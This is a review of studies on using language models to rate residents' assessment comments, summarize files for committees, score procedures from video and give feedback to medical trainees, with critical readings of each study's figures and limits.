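*Automated Evaluation of Reflection and Feedback Quality in Workplace-Based Assessments* (2025) examined entrustment assessments from Taiwan's nationwide platform for ear, nose and throat residents. Two education experts read 300 of them and judged 34.7% of the faculty comments to be low quality. They classed most of these (80 comments) as irrelevant, meaning off-topic, superficial or unconnected to the case, so no model could get a fair entrustment level from them.

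The researchers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to sort comments by quality. It was right 92% of the time with two categories and 67% with four. Across the whole platform, it classed 50.6% of faculty feedback as high quality in the pilot year and 88.9% in 2024–2025. Faculty may well have improved as they got used to the system. But the same method classed 99.5% of residents' written reflections as high quality in the final year, and the classifier was wrong about 15% of the time on reflections, too often for that figure to be reliable.

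In Ahmad's data, surgical comments written straight after an operation were the most detailed, as expected. But *Doing well* found limited technical feedback in 3,302 assessments of surgical fellows, who are surgeons in further training after residency. The fellows had written at least 1,191 of the assessments about themselves, and for another 987 the record didn't show whether a fellow or a supervisor had written them. A training program that gave a model all the assessments would mix trainees' views of themselves with their supervisors' views.

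Assessments in outpatient clinics can have the same weakness. *Early experience with Mini-CEX in otorhinolaryngology residency* reported on short, structured observations of residents seeing patients. Scores rose with training year, as they should, but the researchers suspected they were inflated. They concluded that the documentation of specific, usable feedback needed the most improvement.

Sometimes a supervisor hasn't watched the resident but can still submit a comment, and a model can't reliably detect this. In interviews with 20 internal medicine residents in Toronto, summarized in the International Conference on Residency Education's *Conference Research Abstracts* (2025), almost all were concerned that entrustment assessments involved too little observation and feedback.

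In another study from the same conference, researchers at Queen's University in Ontario mixed 110 sentences from real comments about radiology residents with 110 that GPT-3.5 had made up. Two faculty members identified the source correctly 80.5% of the time, but found it harder when the real and made-up sentences were both vague. A comment that experienced readers struggle to distinguish from a made-up one is unlikely to support a milestone level.

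### Rating the comments instead of the residents

A model can also rate the quality of the comments themselves, to help faculty write better ones. Because the program is assessing the text itself, the comment contains everything needed for the rating except evidence of whether it is true.

Most of this work uses the Quality of Assessment for Learning (QuAL) score, which runs from 0 to 5. A comment earns up to three points for evidence of what the trainee did, one for a suggestion, and one for connecting the suggestion to the evidence. "Good job, read more" gets a point for its suggestion but almost nothing for evidence. "Kept the field sterile but lost sight of the needle tip twice; move the probe with the needle" would probably get all five points.

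In *Assessing the Quality of Narrative Feedback in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Iftikhar reports that trained human raters gave 7,470 comments about medical students a median score of 2. About 70% of the comments made a suggestion, but only 37% of those suggestions, or about a quarter of all comments, referred to something the supervisor had seen. More than half the comments contained no direct evidence of performance. The students were in clinical skills courses, so the figures may not apply to residents.

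Kwan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Instant Feedback on Feedback*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 2,766 comments about 20 radiology residents. Without further training, both models were good at recognizing whether a comment made a suggestion and whether the suggestion was connected to the evidence, with F1 scores above 0.88. They were poor at judging how much evidence a comment contained, scoring 0.52 (GPT-4o) and 0.32 (GPT-4.1). After training on comments scored by people, those scores rose to 0.83 and 0.85. Most of the remaining errors were in the middle categories, which human raters also find difficult.

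Training seems to matter more than the choice of model. In *Optimizing narrative feedback evaluation in competency based medical education*, GPT-4 scored 0.55 for evidence, while the older GPT-3.5 reached 0.83 after training on scored examples. All of these models are outdated, and a current one might do better from a prompt alone. A program could test this by having faculty score a few hundred of its own comments and comparing their scores with the model's.

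Older systems had similarly mixed results. Verghese and colleagues describe a QuAL model for emergency medicine that scored 87% of comments within one point of the human score. A surgical model in the same review was 83% accurate overall but found only 37% of the comments it was meant to find.

These error rates are tolerable for coaching supervisors to write better comments. Before a supervisor submits a comment, the software could point out that it has no example and ask for one. If the software is wrong, the supervisor loses a few seconds. Prompts are more useful soon after the rotation, while supervisors still remember details. At Stanford, Chemtob and colleagues found that 37% of evaluations entered the system more than a month after the rotation ended, when a supervisor asked for a specific example might have to guess.

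Kwan and colleagues scored old comments, so their results don't show whether faculty would write better ones when prompted. Some might only learn to write what the software scores highly. A comment gets a higher QuAL score if it contains evidence and a suggestion, so a supervisor could get full marks for a detailed account of an encounter they barely watched, even one written by a chatbot. A program that uses such a tool should occasionally ask residents whether the comments describe what happened.

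### Summaries for the committee

Many programs may find a model's summary of the comments more useful than a proposed level. *From Data to Dialogue* describes emergency medicine educators using a model this way to draft committee letters. It reports that the letters became more consistent and specific, but not how often a draft left out something important or included something that nobody had written.

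Studies of clinical summaries give some idea of the errors to expect. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained invented content and 47% omitted relevant information. These rates may not hold for committee summaries today, because GPT-4 is an old model and a resident's file is a different kind of text.

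The kinds of error are more likely to carry over to faculty comments. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined 31 summaries of calls about heart attack patients. Much of the invented content was inference. In one case, the model inferred a liver-related brain disorder from the patient's confusion and history of cirrhosis, though neither doctor had mentioned the disorder. Several times, it reported that a drug had been given when the doctor had said only that it was ready or being considered. Two summaries put events in the wrong order. Reviewers noted more omissions than inaccuracies.

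Similar errors in a resident's file could affect their career. A summary might turn "We discussed whether extra supervision would help" into "required extra supervision", or two late arrivals and a short note into "a pattern of unprofessional behavior". If it reversed the order of events, a resident who struggled in July and recovered by December would seem to be getting worse.

A committee can check a suspicious sentence in a summary against the comments, but omissions are harder to catch because finding them means reading the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save. If 97 comments praise a resident and one describes a dangerous delay in calling for help, a summary of recurring themes could leave out the comment that the committee most needs to discuss. A program can reduce this risk by having the model list every critical comment word for word, separately from the summary.

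*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* offers a good design for testing models that summarize faculty comments. For 100 hospital stays, 22 senior physicians compared summaries by doctors and by a model without knowing which was which. Two reviewers counted the inaccuracies, omissions and inventions in each summary and rated how much harm each error could do. A residency program could do the same with old resident files. It would be important to include summaries by faculty, because a busy committee member who skims a hundred comments will miss some too.

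A more cautious approach is to have software sort the comments by competency and leave the wording alone. This doesn't need an advanced model. *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education*, a review, describes a test on 10,218 comments in which six language models sorted no better than FastText, a much simpler program. Sorting saves less reading than a summary does, but a committee member can still find a misfiled comment in the file, in the supervisor's own words.

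## Can a model assess procedures and bedside behaviour from video?

A general-purpose model can often tell from a video whether a trainee completed an obvious step, such as switching on a defibrillator, but it is much less reliable at judging how well the trainee did it. No published study appears to have tested such a model on video of residents operating or examining patients. The evidence comes from students, members of the public, practice recordings and ten photographs of residents' stitches.

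### What the words leave out

If a resident says "I'm just going to listen to your chest," a transcript records the words but not whether the resident listened carefully in six places or never touched the patient. It also omits posture, tone of voice and whether the patient winced. Without time stamps, it doesn't show whether the resident paused after giving bad news or kept talking.

How much this matters depends on the skill. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* (Dhillon, Lee and Hu, 2026) examined 40 appointments in which final-year dental students in Singapore treated children aged 4 to 12. A faculty member had already scored videos of the appointments out of 20 for how well the student kept the child calm and cooperative. For the study, a researcher scored transcripts of the same appointments out of 15, leaving out the points for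 nonverbal behavior.

The ICC between the video and transcript scores was 0.83. The published confidence interval is consistent with an ICC for the average of two scores, which is equivalent to about 0.71 for a single score. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the raters rather than the lack of video. The paper also reports an ICC of 0.98 between the full video score and the video score without its nonverbal points. The second score makes up three-quarters of the first, so their close agreement is weak evidence about whether nonverbal behavior matters.

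Reading a transcript took 12 minutes on average, while the videos lasted 73 minutes. The reading time doesn't include the work of the company that transcribed the videos by hand. A busy supervisor could reasonably read the transcript instead of watching the video when assessing a skill that depends mostly on talking.

The case for having a model score the transcripts is weaker. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high scored them without any video. Their ICCs with the researcher were 0.73 and 0.67, or about 0.57 and 0.50 for single scores. Each model scored every transcript three times, but GPT-4o gave the same total all three times for only 7 of the 40 appointments, and o4-mini-high for only 4. The highest and lowest totals differed by an average of 1.7 points for GPT-4o and 2.9 for o4-mini-high. Dhillon and colleagues used the most common or middle score of the three, so a program that ran the model once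 would probably get lower agreement.

### How a model processes a recording

General models usually analyze a video as a series of still frames extracted at intervals, sometimes along with the sound. If the limit is 128 frames, a 15-minute recording yields one frame about every seven seconds. If a needle slips and is back in place within a second, the frames probably won't show it.

*Complementary Error Patterns Between Human Evaluators and GPT-4o in Video-Based Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Park, Choi and Lee, 2026) explains why chest compressions are especially difficult to assess from video. Guidelines call for up to 120 compressions a minute, or two a second, so a system needs at least four frames a second to capture the top and bottom of each one. ChatGPT probably extracted one or two frames a second. A single camera also cannot directly measure compression depth in centimeters, and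 the rescuer's hands hide part of the chest.

The choice of frames can matter as much as their number. *SurgSkill-Bench* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained several purpose-built systems on one-minute clips of surgical practice, using 16 frames from each clip. One system's AUROC for identifying above-median clips rose from 0.57 to 0.86 when the frames were chosen where the picture had changed, instead of at even intervals. A gain this large needs confirming, particularly because the same trainee could appear in both the training and test clips.

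### Chest compressions, checked by sensors

Park and colleagues filmed 110 members of the public performing resuscitation on a manikin whose sensors recorded each compression, which provided an unusually good reference standard. Certified instructors and GPT-4o scored 12 items as adequate or inadequate.

The instructors and GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly on discrete steps, such as checking for a response, calling for help and turning on the defibrillator. They agreed poorly on compression depth and on recoil, which means letting the chest rise fully between compressions. The sensors show how often the instructors were right and how often GPT-4o was.

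| What the sensors recorded | Instructors on site gave the correct rating | GPT-4o gave the correct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate depth | 81% | 41% |
| Inadequate depth | 48% | 76% |
| Full recoil | 78% | 36% |
| Incomplete recoil | 25% | 69% |

The instructors were too lenient and GPT-4o was too strict, so Park and colleagues suggest using the model as a second reader to catch poor technique that instructors let through. This would help only if both raters can tell good performance from bad to some extent. For recoil, the instructors mostly chose "adequate" and GPT-4o mostly chose "inadequate". If a rater guesses, the percentage of adequate performances rated correctly and the percentage of inadequate ones rated correctly add up to about 100. The instructors' percentages for recoil add up to 103 and GPT-4o's to 105, so neither did much better than guessing.

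GPT-4o may also have scored strictly because the researchers had refined its prompt to make its scoring "strict and conservative". For these two skills, a program would do better to use the manikin's sensors.

### Filmed OSCE procedures

*Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* (2025) tested models on filmed examinations taken by 196 students in their first three years of medical school at a Turkish university. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 scored each student, as did a live examiner and two physicians who watched the recordings. Each checklist step earned 0, 1 or 2 points.

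| Procedure | Students | Maximum score | Average from the three humans | Average from the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection into a muscle | 43 | 30 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| Tying a square knot | 58 | 18 | 10.4 | 16.1 |
| Basic life support | 47 | 20 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| Inserting a urinary catheter | 48 | 30 | 27.0 | 26.7 |

The abstract states that the models scored higher on all four skills, but the paper's figures show a slightly lower average for the catheter.

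Knot tying had the largest gap. ChatGPT-4o's scores for it averaged 17.1 out of 18, and their standard deviation was 0.9, compared with 5.8 to 7.0 for the human raters. ChatGPT-4o gave almost everyone nearly full marks, so its scores are of very little use for identifying who could tie a knot.

One possible cause is that the researchers appear to have used the same conversation for successive students, so earlier scores could have influenced later ones. Park and colleagues avoided this by starting a new session for each video. The Turkish researchers also put students' names in the prompt, a practice residency programs shouldn't copy.

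The researchers conclude that the models did better on visible steps than on spoken ones. For many visible steps, the average difference from the human scores was near zero. For ensuring privacy verbally before an injection, ChatGPT-4o scored students 1.29 points too high on average on a 2-point item, so it must have credited many students with something the human raters hadn't heard. The paper doesn't establish that ChatGPT-4o processed the soundtrack, so its scores for spoken steps may have been guesses.

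The apparent advantage for visible steps is uncertain. If nearly every student inserts the needle correctly, a model that always awards 2 points will have almost no bias on that step, regardless of what the video shows. Knot tying is also entirely visible, yet it had the worst results. It may be more useful to distinguish large, discrete actions from fine finger movements.

The human scores were also a poor standard. On knot tying, the three raters' averages ranged from 8.3 to 12.5, though all three were well below both models' scores.

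### Surgical skill

Surgeons often rate technique with OSATS, the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills, which scores qualities such as respect for tissue and economy of movement from 1 to 5. An earlier benchmark, *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* (2025), found that GPT-4o and Gemini were good at recognizing the contents of a surgical scene and the stage of the operation, but had difficulty assessing skill.

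Newer models still seem weak at scoring performance from video. In *X-AQA*, Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026) had three models released that year score recordings of robotic surgery practice on a modified OSATS scale and recordings of patients' back exercises on a clinical scale. Across both sets, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.30 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.19 for GPT-6.1 Sol. The paper combines the surgical and exercise results for these models, so their correlation for surgery alone could be higher or lower.

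The surgical test was also harder than a real assessment would be. The researchers cut each recording into segments of up to 32 seconds and compared the model's score for a segment with the surgeon's score for the whole recording. If a trainee fumbled the first stitch and then recovered, a model that correctly gave the first segment a low score would appear wrong because the surgeon's overall score was higher.

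The only test on residents' own work used photographs. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) studied five ophthalmology residents on a course in London. Each resident had 10 minutes to stitch a 10 cm wound in pig tissue before the teaching, and another 10 minutes to do so afterwards. A senior colleague who didn't know which photographs were taken before the teaching scored all ten on a purpose-made rubric, and three models scored each photograph three times.

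| Rater | Average before (1 to 5) | Average after | Change | Residents who improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.90 | 3.71 | +0.82 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.23 | 3.00 | +0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.79 | 3.00 | +0.21 | 3 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.69 | 2.89 | +0.19 | 5 of 5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave a 3 for about 70% of items, which left little room to show improvement. No model gave a 5. ChatGPT-4o, by contrast, scored knot tying generously, but the practical problem is similar because most trainees get nearly the same score.

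GPT-5.5's result is more promising than the small average change in its scores suggests. It scored all five residents higher after the course, and its ranking of the ten photographs for overall quality correlated with the expert's at 0.79. A program might get better assessments from the model by giving it reference photographs for each score, or by asking it which of two closures is better. Mushtaq and colleagues propose both methods but did not test them.

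The comparison involved five residents and one expert, so the ranking of the three models could easily be due to chance. The expert also taught on the course and helped write the rubric. A photograph shows only the finished closure, and a resident who repeatedly crushed the wound edge with forceps might still leave a neat row of stitches.

### Systems built to measure surgery

Much of the stronger evidence on automated surgical assessment comes from purpose-built computer vision systems trained on rated surgical videos. These systems can use far more of a recording. *SurgFusion-Net* (2026), for example, extracts ten frames a second, an average of 7,559 per video in one of its datasets, and outlines the instruments in every frame.

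Ding and colleagues report that a purpose-built system was 86% accurate at judging whether a given error had occurred in recordings of laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery practice. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, was 55% accurate, little better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 77% after the researchers trained it on videos of rated human movement, including some from the same dataset.

The Turkish researchers cite a 2022 trial of AI tutoring in simulated surgery as support for AI's accuracy on procedures. That trial tested a purpose-built system and predates ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of how well a general model like ChatGPT can assess video.

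Purpose-built systems also have limits. Verghese and colleagues describe one for cataract surgery that detected instruments almost perfectly, with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.93 to 0.998, but was much less accurate at classifying the surgeon's skill, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.69.

They may also fail on unfamiliar recordings. In *Toward Cross-Rubric Surgical Skill Assessment via Joint Embedding Prediction*, Cheng, Abdul-Muhsin and colleagues (2026) trained a system on videos of medical students stitching, with OSATS scores from three raters. It sorted new videos from the same collection into three skill levels with 85% accuracy. The researchers then trained a version on only two of the eight OSATS items and applied it to the robotic practice recordings that Ding and colleagues also used. Its rank correlation with the surgeon's scores was 0.27 for stitching and 0.25 for knot tying.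 Ranking the trials from fastest to slowest gave higher correlations, 0.34 and 0.72.

Any proposed system should therefore have to assess skill more accurately than a baseline that uses only the time taken. Speed isn't the same as skill, and a program that rewarded it would teach residents to rush. But duration is one of the most informative clues, and Cheng and colleagues removed it by giving their system the same number of clips from every trial and no information about the trial's length. A program that tests a general model could easily include the duration in the prompt.

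Some developers combine the two approaches. In *Generating Natural-Language Surgical Feedback* (2025), a purpose-built model analyzes the video, including how the instruments move, and GPT-4o turns its output into written feedback. *Evaluation of basic life support practice skills based on artificial intelligence technology* describes a system for assessing new nurses in Shanghai that combines body tracking, speech recognition and a manikin with distance sensors. This design is more sensible than asking one general model to estimate everything from a few still frames, because the system measures compression depth directly. But it requires equipment and engineering that many residency programs don't have, and a manikin's sensors can't help a supervisor assess how a resident examines a real patient.

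## Is the feedback accurate, and do trainees learn from it?

Experts often rate a model's written feedback as highly as faculty's, and students who practice with automated feedback tend to do somewhat better in later simulated examinations. There is less evidence that the feedback accurately describes the trainee, and very little about what residents learn from it.

An educator can judge from the text alone whether a comment is clear and specific. Checking whether it is accurate requires comparing it with a recording, a transcript or the trainee's own note. Finding out whether trainees learn from the feedback requires assessing them again later and comparing them with similar trainees who didn't receive it.

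### What the quality scales reward

Researchers can rate a model's feedback with the QuAL score, which they also use for supervisors' comments. It gives points for evidence and for a suggestion connected to that evidence. Another scale, EFeCT, includes context, such as when and where the encounter took place or the kind of patient. Both scales run from 0 to 5.

These scales help catch vague comments, but QuAL has no item for whether the evidence is correct or whether the suggestion addresses the trainee's most important mistake.

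Suppose a resident interviews a man with sudden chest pain that spreads to his back. The resident decides that it is a heart attack and proposes a blood thinner, without considering a tear in the aorta. If the aorta is torn, the drug could kill him. The model writes:

> Your patient was a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pain. You established when it began, where it spread and how severe it was, and you explained the ECG in plain language. You didn't ask about his family history. Next time, before you summarize, ask whether a parent or sibling had heart disease.

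This feedback would probably get all five QuAL points, and it includes the context that EFeCT assesses. Every sentence in it could also be true. But the resident would still not know about the dangerous decision, and might reasonably conclude that family history was the main problem.

If the resident had never explained the ECG, the comment would be partly false, but a rater who hadn't seen the transcript would give it the same score.

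### Perfect scores in neurology

*Quality of Narrative Feedback Generated by a Large Language Model* (Fruitman, Severin and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from GPT-4o with feedback from faculty. Four medical students each worked through five neurology cases on a chatbot platform, producing 20 transcripts. GPT-4o and three experts commented on how the students gathered the history and examination findings. GPT-4o and two physicians commented on the students' assessment and plan. All of them had a list of key points the case authors expected students to cover. Neurology educators then scored the comments without being told who had written them.

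| | GPT-4o | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination: comments that addressed key points | 20 of 20 | 39 of 60 |
| History and examination: median QuAL | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| History and examination: median EFeCT | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Assessment and plan: comments that addressed key points | 20 of 20 | 39 of 40 |
| Assessment and plan: median QuAL | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Assessment and plan: median EFeCT | 4.5 | 4.3 |

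GPT-4o had a statistically significant advantage on the history and examination, but the small difference on the assessment and plan was not significant. The paper gives identical medians and quartiles for faculty on both scales in the first part, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

Both raters gave every GPT-4o history comment 5 out of 5, so the scales couldn't show whether some were better than others. The comparison also slightly favored GPT-4o, because each faculty score averaged the scores of three experts' comments and could reach 5 only if all three received a 5.

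Faculty mentioned the key points less often than GPT-4o did, but their feedback wasn't necessarily worse. Fruitman and colleagues suggest that the experts may have concentrated on what they considered most urgent, while GPT-4o covered the whole list. A neurologist who skips four minor gaps to discuss one that could lead to a patient losing their sight might score lower but teach the resident more.

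A medical education consultant judged all 20 of GPT-4o's comments on the assessment and plan to be medically accurate. This is encouraging, but the comments were about only four students, and even 20 independent comments without an error would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 17%.

A check of medical accuracy can also miss errors about what the student did. One of the cases involved giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. A comment could correctly explain why the patient needs steroids, but praise the student for ordering them when the student never mentioned them. The paper doesn't describe a check of each statement against the transcript.

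The key points probably helped GPT-4o a lot. If the list for the chest pain case had included "considers a tear in the aorta", a model would have been much more likely to mention it. But an educator has to anticipate the error and write it down first. Educators can do this for a library of practice cases, but nobody writes key points for each new patient on a ward.

### What supervisors know that the log doesn't contain

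Kondo, Donkers and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Versus Human Supervisor Feedback on Medical Students’ Clinical Clerkship Logs*, used feedback from everyday training. Students on hospital placements at Nagoya University in Japan record what they did and learned, and a supervisor comments on each week's entries. The researchers had GPT-4o comment on 161 of these weekly logs, written by 47 students. Ten faculty members and ten students then compared its feedback with the supervisors' comments.

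| Rated from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o | Supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for a good log | 4.43 | 2.73 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 4.36 | 2.98 |
| Is accurate | 4.18 | 3.80 |
| Prioritizes what matters | 4.05 | 3.37 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.56 | 4.33 |

GPT-4o scored higher on all five items in a simple comparison of averages, but only the first two differences remained significant in an analysis better suited to five-point ratings. GPT-4o also had the clearest advantage on those two items, because its prompt contained the scoring criteria and the supervisors never saw them. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge this and say the study compares an AI system optimized for the rubric with supervisors' ordinary practice.

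That comparison is still useful to a program director, who has to work with ordinary practice. Supervisors' comments averaged 98 Japanese characters, about a quarter the length of GPT-4o's. Some amounted to "Thank you for your hard work", and one looked copied and pasted. Supervisors' scores also varied much more than GPT-4o's, so the model's main benefit may be that it rarely writes a useless comment.

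The raters also described differences that the scores didn't capture. Supervisors could describe how a student behaved on the ward, correct a misunderstanding or add something that the student hadn't recorded. GPT-4o had only the log. It sometimes treated a missing entry as a sign that the student had done no work that day, and it often advised students on improving their logs instead of their patient care. One faculty rater noted that it had missed errors in the student's medical terms.

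The accuracy ratings don't establish whether the feedback was true, because the raters could compare it with the log but hadn't watched the student. The faculty and student raters gave GPT-4o's feedback the same accuracy score only 36% of the time. The weighted kappa was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the supervisors' comments. Kappa tends to be low when most scores are high, but the 36% agreement is also low, so the ratings are weak evidence that the feedback was accurate.

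### Why psychiatrists preferred ChatGPT

*Generative Artificial Intelligence versus Faculty* (Cleaves, 2026) reports the strongest expert preference for AI feedback. Medical students watched a video of a psychiatric interview and wrote a mental status exam, a structured description of the patient's appearance, mood, thinking and behavior. Three psychiatrists compared feedback from a faculty member and GPT-4o for the 43 lowest-scoring students, and preferred GPT-4o's in 93% of cases.

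The psychiatrists' preference for GPT-4o's feedback is striking, but a single faculty member wrote all the human feedback. In one published example, the faculty member asked the student to read an article about mental status exams and briefly mentioned the sections the student got wrong. GPT-4o's comments explained what to change in particular sections. The psychiatrists may have been right to prefer them, but another teacher could have written better feedback.

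One of GPT-4o's comments also shows why a preference for feedback is a poor test of its accuracy. GPT-4o wrote that a student's description of insight as absent and judgment as poor "accurately reflects the patient's condition". According to the paper, GPT-4o generated its feedback from the students' written exams, so unless its instructions also described the patient in the video, it had no basis for calling the description accurate.

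The students' ratings are much weaker evidence. They gave GPT-4o's feedback 4.22 out of 5 and the faculty member's 3.50, but only students who scored 8 or more out of 10 received feedback from GPT-4o. These students may have been happier with their feedback because they had done well. Fewer than half of each group answered the survey, and only 18 respondents had received faculty feedback.

Cleaves also reports that the psychiatrists had difficulty identifying the source. They attributed 23% of GPT-4o's comments and 71% of the faculty member's to AI. If they had been guessing, those percentages should have been about the same. They seem to have noticed a difference but mistaken which source was which, perhaps because they assumed a person had written the more detailed version. In Nagoya, all 20 raters identified every source correctly, partly because GPT-4o's Japanese sounded like a translation.

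### The trainee may be the best judge of what happened

Trainees know what they said during an interview, which an outside rater may not. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT and Gemini feedback in scenario-based clinical reasoning* (Ülkü, Torun and Öncü, 2026), 32 final-year medical students in Turkey each interviewed a virtual patient with iron deficiency anemia, then received feedback from ChatGPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both the students and two medical education specialists rated the feedback on 11 items, each scored from 0 to 2.

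Average scores were high, from 1.75 to 1.91. But the students gave their lowest rating to whether the feedback stuck to what they had said, without unsupported inferences. The specialists gave the same item one of their highest ratings. The specialists appear to have rated the feedback reports without the interviews, which would explain why they didn't notice such inferences.

The specialists gave scientific accuracy one of their lowest ratings. Raters also commented that the feedback sometimes identified clinical errors poorly. Two specialists and one case are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the disagreement suggests that experts rating feedback can miss errors that a trainee would notice.

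Some errors would also be hard for trainees to notice. A student who asked about diet can object when the feedback says they forgot to, but can't easily tell that it has left out a diagnosis they have never heard of. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* (Hu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which medical students trained to evaluate AI output identified its errors with only 56% accuracy.

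A residency program could use a few dozen recorded encounters to test whether a model's feedback is accurate and whether it mentions the resident's most serious error. A clinician would write down that error before reading the feedback, then mark each statement in the feedback as supported by the recording, contradicted by it or impossible to check. The radiology readers who assessed GPT-4o's comments on residents' reports could do part of this because they had both versions of each report, but most studies of feedback quality don't report anything similar.

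### Practice and feedback in one package

*AI-Standardized Clinical Examination Training on OSCE Performance* (Lavigne, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger randomized trials of whether trainees learn from large language models. Between November 2023 and January 2024, researchers in France assigned 247 students early in their clinical training to standard preparation or to a GPT-4 platform that simulated patients and assessed the students' performance. After two and a half months, faculty scored both groups in an OSCE.

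The median examination score was 11.4 in the AI group and 10.7 in the control group, a difference of 0.7 points (95% confidence interval 0 to 1.2, p = 0.02). If the marks were out of 20, as is usual in France, the difference is about 3.5% of the maximum. The difference is probably real but small. Faculty scored the examination, so the result doesn't depend on a model's scoring.

The trial can't show that the automated feedback caused the improvement. Students in the AI group also had extra cases to practice on, and practicing a timed interview should help even without feedback. They felt more prepared and less stressed, and fewer missed the examination (0.8% versus 4.9%). To separate these effects, the trial would have needed a third group that used the same simulated patients without feedback.

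A smaller trial came close to testing practice alone. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, randomly assigned 50 British medical students to their usual communication course with or without a GPT-4o-mini patient. Only later versions of the simulator included a system for evaluating students' performance. The AI group's OSCE scores improved by an estimated 4.4 points more than the control group's, but the difference was not significant.

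The trial is far too small to show that practice doesn't work without feedback. The confidence interval ran from −13.6 to 22.4 points, or from about 0.6 standard deviations worse to one standard deviation better. Five of the 22 students in the AI group also didn't complete the required practice.

Other trials of simulated patients have mixed results. Wang and colleagues reported that, in a trial of 56 students, those who practiced with a GPT patient scored 86.8 on a clinical examination, while those who practiced through role play scored 73.6. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI patient with actors in a trial of 378 students. Students thought their communication improved with both, but slightly more with the actors. These comparisons concern the simulated patient as much as the feedback.

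A correlation between practice and examination scores is even weaker evidence. In *Association of Preexamination AI Virtual-Patient Trainer Scores*, 473 students' scores on an AI practice platform correlated with their OSCE scores at 0.39. The number of practice sessions correlated with OSCE scores at only 0.21. Good students tend to score well on both, and keen students tend to practice more, so neither figure shows that extra sessions raise scores.

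### Feedback on its own

*AI-generated Feedback Following Social Robotic Virtual Patient Interactions and Medical Student Performance* (Borg, Schiött and colleagues, 2026) is the best attempt to isolate the effect of the feedback. It studied 115 students on a rheumatology placement at Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. All the students worked through the same nine virtual patients, five of which were played by a talking robotic head, and attended the same kind of seminars with consultants. After each robot case, 61 of the students also received about a page of written feedback from OpenAI models.

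The models first scored the transcript against a rubric, then wrote feedback from those scores. In earlier testing, the rubric scores matched rheumatologists' judgments 82% of the time (kappa 0.68).

At the end of the placement's virtual clinic, each student interviewed an actor while a rheumatologist scored the student out of 10. The rheumatologist didn't know which students had received feedback.

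| Part of the examination | Maximum | With AI feedback | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the consultation | 3.0 | 2.76 | 2.62 |
| General medical history | 3.5 | 2.46 | 2.03 |
| History specific to the complaint | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| Diagnosis and management | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Closing the consultation | 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Total | 10.0 | 7.39 | 6.68 |

The total difference was 0.70 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 1.06), or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. With a pass mark of 6, 97% of the feedback group passed, compared with 80% of the others.

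About 60% of the gain came from the general history, which covers past illnesses, medications, allergies, lifestyle and family history. Students should ask almost every patient about these, and a model can easily detect when they haven't. The more specific history didn't improve. Students seem to have learned a useful routine, but the results provide little evidence that they learned to reason better. This isn't surprising, because the feedback didn't cover diagnosis or management.

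The study was not randomized. The researchers assigned students by hospital site and alternated the sites each week, so a better seminar or a stronger group of students could have contributed to the difference. Students also practiced in twos and threes, so their 115 results provide less information than 115 independent results would. The examination took place immediately after the last case, so we don't know whether the students still asked about allergies a month later.

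The Swedish results also suggest that feedback can help even when the model makes mistakes. If a model wrongly tells a student that they forgot to ask about medications, the student may be annoyed but will probably remember to ask next time. But a mistaken comment about when to give a blood thinner could harm a patient, so an error rate that is acceptable for a history checklist shouldn't be accepted for treatment advice.

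*Effects of ChatGPT-generated immediate feedback integrated into VR-based OSCEs* describes a randomized trial that also kept the cases the same. Sixty-five nursing students completed virtual reality stations twice, a week apart, once with ChatGPT feedback and once without it. They communicated better and made more accurate decisions with the feedback. But the paper describes the feedback as real-time, so students may have done better because they had help during the station, rather than because they learned something that would last after the help stopped. If students who had ChatGPT first did learn something lasting, it would have helped them in the second period too, making the difference look smaller than it was.

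### When the same model teaches and grades

Hu and colleagues tested adding AI feedback to teachers' feedback at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Fifty medical students on placement each wrote an admission record at the start and end of a rotation. All received feedback from a teacher, and half also received scores and suggestions from DeepSeek-V3, which the teacher then discussed with them. At the end, the AI group's adjusted average score was 11.15 out of 20, compared with 9.09 for the others (p = 0.04).

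The raw scores are less impressive, because three-quarters of the difference in change came from the control group's decline. The AI group improved by 0.48 points, while the control group fell by 1.42. There is no obvious reason why a rotation with ordinary teaching would make students worse at writing records. The control students may have had different patients or less time, or their high starting scores may have been partly luck.

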